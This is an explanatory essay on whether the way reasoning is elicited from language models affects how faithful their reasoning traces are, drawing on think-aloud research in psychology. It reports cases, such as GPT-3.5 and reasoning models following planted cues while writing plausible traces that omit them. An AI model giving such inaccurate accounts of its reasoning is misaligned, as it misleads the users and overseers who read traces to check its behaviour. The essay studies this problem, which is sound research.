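# Does the way reasoning is elicited change how faithful the reasoning trace is?

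## How models are made to reason in words, and what a faithful trace would be

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace ("trace" for short). Developers can get a model to produce a trace in several ways, and users, auditors and safety researchers read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. There has been good evidence since at least 2023 that this account can be misleading.

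The best-known case of an unfaithful trace comes from an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) describes and extends. Turpin's group gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples in which the right option was always "(A)". The models tended to answer (A) on the new question too. Their traces contained arguments for (A) on its merits but no mention of the pattern in the examples.

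A planted pointer to an answer like this is called a cue. Chua's group asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a question about oil spills. Without a cue, the model wrote that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. With a cue towards B, it wrote that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance. Each explanation seems plausible on its own. The group also read 1,040 answers that followed a cue. For most kinds of cue, they found no trace that mentioned it, and for the two exceptions, the original GPT-3.5 mentioned it 4% of the time.

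Newer models trained to reason at length do better than GPT-3.5, though unevenly. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites earlier Anthropic work in which such models acknowledged some kinds of cue only 25% of the time. By the paper's own keyword count, models acknowledged the cue in 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in 28.6% of the answers that followed.

### Why a trace can carry computation

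A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process formally. Given the whole sequence so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back in.

Each of these passes runs through a fixed stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information only moves up the stack during a pass. A longer question adds computation within each layer but does not add layers. Information can return from the top of the stack to the bottom only through the token the model has just written, which is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the trace as working memory. Li's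 group quantified the benefit of a trace. Without one, the depth of the stack limits how many steps a model can do one after another, and with T written steps the limit rises to T.

Multiplying a long list of permutations, for example, is hard to do in parallel because order matters, but a model that writes down the running product after each item only has to do one multiplication at a time. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on such problems. The models solved problems of every length tested when they had their traces, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers erased the traces. Erasing the traces of larger open reasoning models lowered their accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME by between 0.52 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

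So on hard enough problems the trace helps produce the answer. It may still not be a true or even readable description of how the model got there, and He's group say that their theorems require neither. They also found that shuffling the sentences of a finished trace did no harm, while shuffling its tokens was as bad as erasing it. This is a reason for caution, because it means the finished trace already contains the result and the final step does not need the argument in order.

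Many questions are also easy enough for a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% on a set of easy school science questions both with and without a trace.

### Four ways to elicit a trace

**Prompting** changes only the input. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples with written-out steps before the question. Google's PaLM 540B wrote its own steps in response and set a record on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Neither method changes the weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the trace is shaped by whatever earlier training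 taught the model about how explanations should look. Korbak's group consider this a drawback, because prompted traces come under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model outputs.

**Steering** leaves the weights alone too, but intervenes in the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on while the model processes a text. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, took about 300 questions and made two versions of each, one with an instruction to think step by step and one with an instruction to answer immediately. They recorded the activations at one layer, averaged them over tokens and questions, and subtracted:

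$$v = \text{mean activation (step by step)} - \text{mean activation (immediately)}$$

The result is a steering vector. They multiplied it by a constant and added it at the chosen layer while the model worked on questions without the step-by-step instruction. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, scored 79.2% on GSM8K when they added the vector once, against 73.9% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. The signal that steers the trace is therefore a contrast between two of the model's own ways of responding. It is less clear how much of this is elicitation in the strict sense, since models of this kind often write some steps unasked. In one of the paper's examples, the unsteered model already wrote out steps, and steering made them fuller.

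In **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), developers collect questions with written solutions and adjust the model's weights to make each next token of the solution more probable. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to make several small reasoning models from its large one, R1. SFT trains a model to match text that someone else wrote, without comparing that text to the computation by which the model gets its answers. The model could therefore in principle learn to write out reasoning without relying on it.

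**Outcome-based reinforcement learning** (RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) also changes the weights, but works from the model's own attempts. In the procedure that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model writes 16 responses to each question. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the submitted code on test cases, and gives response *i* a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then compares each response with its group:

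$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and four of the 16 responses are correct. Each correct response gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the whole of each correct response, including its trace, more probable, and the whole of each wrong one less probable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, so a trace with a mistake in the middle earns full credit if the answer is correct. In the terms of Korbak's group, training shapes the trace much as it shapes activations, only through its contribution to a rewarded answer.

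DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way directly from a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### Why "an RL model" is rarely only that

DeepSeek developed R1 to address those faults. It first used SFT on thousands of conversational, readable traces, then reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. The company then sampled outputs from the resulting model, filtered them, and used them for another round of SFT, with about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a second stage of reinforcement learning, the helpfulness reward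 was based only on the final summary, while the harmlessness reward was based on the whole response, including the trace.

Imitation set the style of R1's traces before reinforcement learning, and two of its rewards then acted on the trace directly, although R1 is often the first example people give of outcome-based training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models.

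Many developers add a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning called preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred of two outputs. The "Think" models of the Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, go from base model to SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. The order varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the sequence for Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage. Olmo 3 also has "RL-Zero" versions, which skip SFT and DPO, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), so they are among the few public models that the term "RL model" fully describes.

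### What a faithful trace would be

The usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The oil-spill traces were plausible. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the forecast. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

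Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. In one problem from Zhang and Viteri's paper, four schools each send two basketball teams, and each team has five players and a coach. The unsteered model counted six people per school instead of twelve and answered 24 instead of 48. If that mistake produced the 24, the trace is a faithful record of bad reasoning. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness not to use answer keys or human ratings of quality. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees rather than as a yes or no, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

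Researchers have no independent transcript of the model's "true" reasoning to compare the trace with, so in practice they measure one of three things.

**Influence** is the causal effect of the trace on the answer, meaning that the answer changes when the trace is changed. A trace can come before the answer without influencing it, because the model's answer may already be fixed when the trace begins. The trace is then a post-hoc justification. Lanham's group cut traces short and asked for the answer early. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

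**Disclosure** is whether the trace names a factor known to have changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They first recorded the model's ordinary answer, then added a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C was a different option. They counted only the questions on which the model switched to C. Across three small models, at least 80% of the traces for those questions did not mention the cue.

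The same paper shows that a trace can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava took the traces that had omitted the cue and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but these traces are still of little use to someone who reads them to find hidden cues.

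**Predictive value** is how much the trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed a second model a patient profile and the first model's diagnosis, then asked it to predict the first model's diagnosis of a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. Across 18 models and seven datasets, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and a perfect score. Most of these explanations were addressed to the user, but the conclusion also held for traces. Some explanations failed badly. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

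The second trace in the oil-spill example fails on disclosure because it leaves out the cue. It also fails on predictive value, because a reader who believed it would expect the model to choose B on the plain question, and the model chose A. Its influence is unclear from this example, since the argument about oil breaking down may have led the model to B, or the model may have settled on B before producing the argument.

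### The question

Does the elicitation method change any of these, if the model and the questions stay the same?

Testing whether elicitation affects faithfulness requires holding both the base model and the questions fixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares 16 leading models by how often removing a step from the trace changes the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. For Claude Opus it was at most 15% on all six. Reinforcement learning could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two companies' systems, including their base models and training data. Lanham's results ranged from under 10% to over 60% with one model and one style of prompt, so variation between questions could easily hide an effect of elicitation.

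Prompting and steering leave a model's weights unchanged, so they can be compared on exactly the same model. SFT and reinforcement learning produce new weights, so the closest equivalent is to train one base model in different ways, or to compare checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every stage and checkpoint of that model family, which lets outsiders make these comparisons.

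There is some reason to expect the traces of distilled models to differ from those of models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the abilities of reasoning models by steering their base models at the right moments. They recovered about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning alone and about 11% for distilled ones. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Because these results concern performance, they leave open whether either type of trace is more faithful.

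Elicitation might affect faithfulness by changing the model's computation, or by changing only how well the words match that computation. Psychologists faced the same two possibilities when they began asking people to think aloud.

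## When asking people to think aloud changes their thinking

Psychologists ask people to think aloud to study how they solve problems, but have long worried that having to speak changes people's thinking or performance. A method that does this is called reactive. Reactivity is separate from veridicality, which is whether the report is true, because a person could accurately report thinking that the request had already altered. To measure reactivity, researchers compare people who talk while they work with people who do the same task in silence.

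### What people can say without disturbing their thoughts

Most of this research tests a theory that Ericsson and Simon set out in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and developed in the book *Protocol Analysis* (1984 and 1993). In their account, short-term memory holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to, and the person can report those items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might hold the 7, the 45 and then 315, the first intermediate product. They can't report how they got 35 from 7 times 5, because they retrieve it from long-term memory in one step. Highly practised skills also leave little to report, since their intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

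On this account, the effect of speaking depends on what has to happen to a thought before it comes out as words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the thinking | Predicted effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says thoughts that are already in words | Intermediate results in mental multiplication | None | None |
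| 2 | Puts non-verbal thoughts into words | Naming the shape or colour under consideration | Little or none, though the report may have gaps | May be slower |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains something on request | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | Likely to change, and so may accuracy | May be slower |

Explaining is different because the speaker has to produce something that the task did not require. Once people have found a reason for a move, that reason is in short-term memory too, and their next thought can build on it. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) adds that people who must explain themselves lean towards orderly strategies, which are easier to describe. This usually improves performance, but an improvement is as much of a problem as a decline for researchers who want to know how people think when nobody is asking them to explain.

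The instructions therefore matter a great deal. Under the standard instructions in *Protocol Analysis*, people should say everything they are thinking from when they see the question until they answer it, without planning or explaining what they say, as if they were alone and talking to themselves. If they fall silent, the experimenter reminds them to keep talking and says nothing else. Because students in particular are used to explaining themselves, Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36. A good warm-up produces fragments like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four", which a listener could barely follow.

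A few words are enough to turn a think-aloud instruction into a request for explanation. Wang (2005), in *Another Look at Reactivity in L2 Think-Aloud Protocols*, quotes instructions from second-language research that ask readers to report every thought, how they evaluate each piece of information, "and why". In Ericsson and Simon's terms, adding "and why" moves the whole task to Level 3.

### The evidence for the theory

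Much of the early evidence fitted this account. In an experiment by Karpf (1973), which Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning which feature, such as size, colour or border, distinguished the correct letter in a series of pairs. Another 20 people worked silently. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer, as expected if they had to turn pictures into words. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked on the same problems silently. Both groups tried much the same steps about equally often, including the same dead ends.

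Asking people for reasons, by contrast, improved their performance. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs. They had some people state a reason for every move while practising with two to five disks. These people later solved a six-disk version faster and in fewer moves than people who had not given reasons. Wilder and Harvey (1971) then asked one group to state their reasons aloud and another to state them silently. The two groups did equally well, and both needed fewer moves than a control group, so the benefit came from working out a reason rather than from saying it aloud.

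Education researchers have turned this kind of reactivity into a teaching method. A meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues, reported in *The Psychologist*, found that prompting students to explain material to themselves raised their learning outcomes by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. Most of these students wrote down their explanations.

The largest direct test of the theory is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011). They collected 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked silently. For plain thinking aloud, the average effect on performance was r = −.03, where 0 means no effect. It remained close to zero when they controlled for other factors, such as whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain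 their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. All the reporting procedures tended to make tasks take longer.

Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but Double and Birney (2019) make the same distinction in an independent review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. They conclude that thinking aloud is unlikely to be reactive on average unless the procedure demands additional information. They also warn that the effect may depend on the task. An average near zero can't rule that out, because gains on some tasks could cancel out losses on others.

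### Where plain thinking aloud changed performance

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, looked for such differences by giving 24 students four quite different tasks, each with 45 scored problems. Every student did all four tasks, each under a different reporting condition. The instructions asked students to think aloud and did not ask for explanations. Russo and colleagues also used Ericsson and Simon's theory to predict which tasks would be safe.

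| Task | What the theory implied | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | Safe | +20 points | +22% |
| Solving five-letter anagrams | Safe | Not significant | +44% |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | At risk: heavy load on memory | −14 points | +7%, not significant |
| Raven's matrices (completing a visual pattern) | At risk: pictures must become words | Not significant | +7%, not significant |

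The loss in addition is not very surprising, because Ericsson and Simon warned in 1984 that talking could disrupt tasks in which people must keep partial results in mind. The improvement on the gambles is harder for them to explain. The students had to multiply each probability by its payoff in their heads, a purely verbal and numerical task, yet thinking aloud made them considerably more accurate.

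Russo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the students put in more effort because someone would hear their mistakes. Mental multiplication is tedious, and people working in silence may have taken shortcuts. If so, the effect came partly from having an audience rather than from putting thoughts into words. Each combination of task and condition had only six students, so the results warrant some caution. Across all four tasks, the talkers' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the silent controls, but this average hid differences between the tasks.

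The effect of thinking aloud can also depend on age. In *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) had 30 younger and 31 older adults do a short form of Raven's matrices and several other tasks. Thinking aloud improved the older adults' performance on the matrices but made no other difference. A second experiment with 30 older adults, averaging 73 years old, gave the same result. The gains in the two experiments were large, at 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations.

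This finding may be the hardest for the theory to explain, because the procedure asked participants only for their current thoughts. It also comes from Fox, who led the meta-analysis a year later. Double and Birney report that Fox and Charness tested one explanation, that talking helps older people ignore irrelevant information, and found no support for it.

### Problems that need a flash of insight

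A more principled objection is that some thinking never passes through words, so trying to verbalise it could displace it. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) tested this in *Thoughts Beyond Words* with insight problems, where people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one example, a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor exclaims that the boy is the doctor's own son. The solver has to think of the doctor as the boy's mother, and careful reasoning about fathers won't help until that idea comes to mind.

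In the first experiment, 82 students had six minutes for each of six problems. The experimenters interrupted them after two minutes. One group spent 90 seconds writing down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the other did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group 45.8%. The second experiment added a group that worked without interruption, to test whether the crossword had helped by giving people a break. That group solved 51.2%, against 47.5% after a crossword and 37.3% after writing, so the difference is better explained by writing hurting performance. Writing does not seem to have done this by slowing people down, since successful solvers took about as long in each condition and finished well within the limit.

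These two experiments do little to challenge Ericsson and Simon's theory, because the students had to recall and describe their strategies. The next two challenge it more seriously, because participants thought aloud as they worked, with no instruction about what to report. Talking still reduced success on insight problems but not on other problems, and in the fourth experiment it did so even when the researchers encouraged people to consider other approaches. Schooler and colleagues propose that talking leads people to work more with ideas already in mind and to search memory less for the new ones that insight problems need. Schooler and Melcher (1995), in *The ineffability of insight*, again found that verbalising hurt performance only on insight problems.

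Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, tested this explanation better by separating the effect of insight from that of whether a problem was verbal or spatial. They had 40 participants think aloud and 40 work silently on verbal and spatial problems, with some of each type requiring insight and some not. Thinking aloud hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but not significantly more on insight problems than on others. If this is right, the difficulty lies in putting spatial thoughts into words, and some of the apparent effect of insight may have come from the particular puzzles used. The result does not fully support Ericsson and Simon, who expected putting such thoughts into words to slow people down without reducing how many problems they solved.

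### Evidence from software testing and language learning

Companies that test software often ask users to think aloud, either while they use the product or afterwards. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined 29 articles that compared the two methods. Across 16 comparisons with 520 users, those who worked silently and talked later had a task completion rate about 4% higher in relative terms, a difference well within the margin of error. Across nine comparisons with 270 users, those who talked while working were slower by 0.43 standard deviations, which fits the pattern of longer times and unchanged success.

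In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, students who worked silently but knew they would have to report their thoughts afterwards also showed changes in accuracy on some tasks. They may have been memorising things to say, or working more carefully. Comparing thinking aloud with reporting afterwards could therefore miss any effect that both have in common.

Hertzum also describes how hard it is to keep thinking aloud separate from explaining in practice. Even when evaluators use the proper instructions, users volunteer explanations and suggest design improvements, presumably because they know the session is meant to assess the product. Many evaluators encourage this by asking users why they pressed a particular key.

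Research on second-language learners is more mixed. Wang had 30 Chinese speakers read an English text, half of them while thinking aloud. The silent readers understood the text better and were better at recognising phrasal verbs from it, but did no better on a writing task. *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking* compared 28 advanced learners who thought aloud with 46 who read silently. Thinking aloud did not affect comprehension and slightly improved recognition of new vocabulary.

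The second of these experiments, reported in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity*, added equivalence tests, which check whether the data can exclude any difference large enough to matter. The usual statistical test can miss a difference just because there were too few participants, and many older reports of "no reactivity" rest on small samples and lack an equivalence test. In *The Think-Aloud Controversy in Second Language Research* (2010), Melissa Bowles presented a meta-analysis of research on verbal tasks and concluded that reactivity is "dependent on a host of variables". *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (2025) still uses that phrase to describe the field.

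### Even a rating can be reactive

Asking people about their thinking can affect their performance even if they don't have to describe their thoughts. Double and Birney review studies in which participants only rated their confidence after each answer. In one of their own experiments, students who gave ratings did better on Raven's matrices than students who did not. In another, with older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt people who were not. The effect weakened in later work when the researchers replaced the word "confident" with "likely", so the original wording seems to have reminded people of what they already believed about themselves.

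Memory researchers often ask people how likely they are to remember a pair of words. According to a meta-analysis in the same review, making this judgement slightly improves later recall of related pairs but has no effect on recall of unrelated ones. A plausible reason is that people look for a connection between the words to make the judgement, and the connection then helps them remember. As in the Tower of Hanoi result, the request led people to produce information that was useful for the task.

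### What counts as thinking aloud

When an experiment finds reactivity, Ericsson and Simon's usual reply is that the participants were not really thinking aloud. In 1998 they said this about protocols that a critic, Smagorinsky, had offered as evidence that speech transforms thought. They pointed out that the speakers were describing and explaining things to other people. Ericsson (2002) replied similarly to the research on insight and related effects, arguing that its procedures prescribe what people must put into words, whereas proper think-aloud instructions let them express their thoughts freely.

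That is a good answer to some of this research. In one experiment that Schooler and colleagues describe, people who wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who only tasted them. Writing down reasons is plainly Level 3. The answer is weaker for Schooler and colleagues' own third and fourth experiments, and for the research on gambles and on older adults solving Raven's matrices, because all of these used the approved kind of instructions.

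The reply also becomes circular if researchers treat a change in performance as proof that participants must have been explaining their thinking, because then no result could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by classifying the procedure from its instructions and transcripts before they look at the scores. Russo and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution: include a silent control group and compare both accuracy and time. They had used the theory to predict which tasks would be unaffected by thinking aloud, and were wrong about the gambles and Raven's matrices.

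## Whether verbal reports are true, and what carries over to language models

Thinking aloud can leave people's performance unchanged and still give a false account of their thinking. Psychologists have argued about how often this happens since Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who are asked why they did something infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and mistake that inference for an observation of their own minds.

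### People who name the wrong cause

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and later did a word-association task in which they had to, for example, name a detergent. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to bring a particular answer to mind, such as "ocean-moon" for the brand Tide. Across eight such pairs, seeing the pair beforehand doubled the frequency of the target answer, from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

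When the researchers suggested that the pairs had had an effect, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had. But these answers look like guesses. For some target words no students reported an effect, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number the pair had probably influenced.

The cue experiments on language models have much the same design. In the student experiment, though, roughly half of those who gave a target answer after seeing the word pair would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been the true reason for some of them. Nisbett and Wilson concede that other factors may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated. With models, researchers can largely avoid this problem by counting only the answers that change when they add a cue.

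Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested whether people know more about their own judgements than an outsider does. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant and then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. People who had not seen the file estimated how such facts would affect their own judgements.

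For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' 0.98. For ratings of the applicant's likeability, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders again did about as well. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-observation only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This demanding standard applies equally to a model's explanations.

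### Current thoughts and causes

Ericsson and Simon did not dispute most of these results, but they denied that the results discredit thinking aloud. A "why" question asks for a cause, and people don't usually have the causes of their behaviour in mind while they act. If "ocean-moon" made a student more likely to think of Tide without the student noticing the connection, the student has no memory of it to report and can only infer the cause. But people asked to say what they are thinking right now can answer from short-term memory.

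The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon point out that a think-aloud protocol is supposed to contain these things. They also cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), in which people stated a rule before placing each card. The participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

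Both sides also discuss a puzzle from Maier (1931). People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later reported that the hint had helped. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead.

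Ericsson and Simon point out an overlooked detail. The people who did not report the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned the hint. They suggest that in the first group the hint triggered the solution so directly that it left nothing to remember. This explains why people left out the real hint. Ericsson and Simon still need something like Nisbett and Wilson's theory to explain why people credited the useless one, and they accept that people fill gaps in memory by inference.

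They therefore treat omissions as less serious than false statements, and quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". That is reasonable for a psychologist reconstructing how someone solved a puzzle, but less reassuring for someone checking a model's trace to see whether a hidden cue affected the answer, because the failure they are looking for is an omission.

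Recent evidence suggests that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about some kinds of choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had decided. The researchers used computational models to infer the decision process from the choices. People's reports were more accurate than informed observers' guesses, unlike the reports from readers of the job application.

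Think-aloud transcripts can also improve predictions of what people will do. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), 72 people thought aloud while choosing between gambles. A language model then wrote candidate theories of each person's choices, with or without access to the transcript. The transcripts improved the average fit to choices the model had not seen, but helped for only 60% of participants. The transcripts evidently carried some information about how people chose, but this doesn't show that any particular statement in them was true.

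### Forgetting and fabrication

Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of their four tasks. They also had students solve problems silently and then report their thoughts, with either only their answer or the original problem in front of them. They compared the number of statements in these reports with the number students made while thinking aloud.

Students who had only the answer to prompt them reported less on every task than students who had talked throughout. The average fell from 17.7 statements to 4.6 for Raven's matrices and from 10.1 to 7.6 for mental addition. Reports of early steps dropped by 82%, compared with 30% for the final ones. Students who could see the addition problem again produced 13.3 statements, more than those who had talked throughout, which suggests that they were partly working out what they must have done. Russo and colleagues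 conclude that retrospective reports involved substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks.

Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark was imperfect. Students who were adding and talking at once may have left out some steps, so a few of the extra statements could be genuine memories. They also say that testing whether a think-aloud report is true is nearly impossible without a second, simultaneous record of the process. They recommend checking validity empirically in each case instead of relying on a theory to guarantee it. The check they propose, a silent control group, detects reactivity but can't show whether the report is true.

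Researchers can check a language model's reasoning traces case by case in ways that would be impossible with people. They can record the model's activations while it writes, edit the trace, and rerun the same question many times.

### Matching human instructions to model conditions

| What the experimenter asks a person to do | Nearest condition for a model | Main threat to the report |
|---|---|---|
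| Say what you are thinking as you work | A trace before the answer, with no request for reasons | Influences that never reach words |
| Explain each step as you work | A prompt for justified steps | The explaining changes the reasoning |
| Say afterwards how you did it | A question about an answer the model has already given | Plausible reconstruction |
| Work in silence | An answer without a trace | None, since this is the control |

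The first match, between "Let's think step by step" and a plain think-aloud instruction, is the loosest, because the text the prompt produces often reads like a lesson. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026), the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue the think-aloud remarks of chemistry students as if it were a novice. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a worked solution of the whole problem. Its remarks were generally longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training on expert solutions and to the absence of human limits on working memory.

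This experiment shows that psychologists' usual signs of a good protocol are unreliable for models, though it can't show how well the model reports its own computation, because the model was imitating a student. Orderly, complete sentences suggest that a person is explaining something to an audience, but in a model they may simply be a learned style. Untidy traces aren't safe evidence of faithfulness either. R1-Zero's look more like raw human protocols, but they could still omit whatever decided the answer.

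Steering has no counterpart in the table, because it changes the model's activations without giving it any instruction.

### When an unchanged answer is a bad sign

Psychologists want thinking aloud not to affect performance. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud while trying to combine four numbers to make 24, and 60 others did the task without being asked to talk. On the same problems, the think-aloud group succeeded 49% of the time and the control group 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer, but the same problems were hard for both groups. This suggests that people solved the problems in much the same way whether or not they spoke.

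That inference works because people who say nothing can still think. They keep their working memory and can go through as many steps as time allows. A model that has to answer at once loses the steps it would have written down. Developers elicit traces largely because traces improve answers, and models did far worse on hard mathematics problems when He's group erased their traces. A psychologist would call that extreme reactivity, but it is to be expected if the model does some of its reasoning in the trace.

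An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the trace is post-hoc, or that the model used the same short computation both times and described it correctly. The trace made no difference to accuracy on Lanham's easy science questions, which is consistent with either explanation.

Comparing people who think aloud with a silent control tests whether reporting disturbed their thinking. The equivalent comparison for a language model, with and without a reasoning trace, tests whether the model needed the trace to reach its answer. A changed answer doesn't establish that the trace is faithful, because a trace can influence the answer and still leave out the cue, as Zaman and Srivastava found. Whether the trace discloses the cue has to be tested separately.

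### Training the one who reports

People also learn how to talk about their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson discuss clinical psychologists and stockbrokers who could say with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different pieces of evidence. They suspect that these professionals were reciting rules from their training, and could have done so before seeing any cases. They suggest checking this by asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts the stockbroker's own choices as well as the self-report does, the self-report adds no information.

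Supervised fine-tuning creates a similar risk. A model trained on textbook solutions may write out the textbook method regardless of how it reached its answer. When it does use that method, the trace will be accurate, but not because the model is reporting what it did. The equivalent check for a model is to measure the predictive value of its trace.

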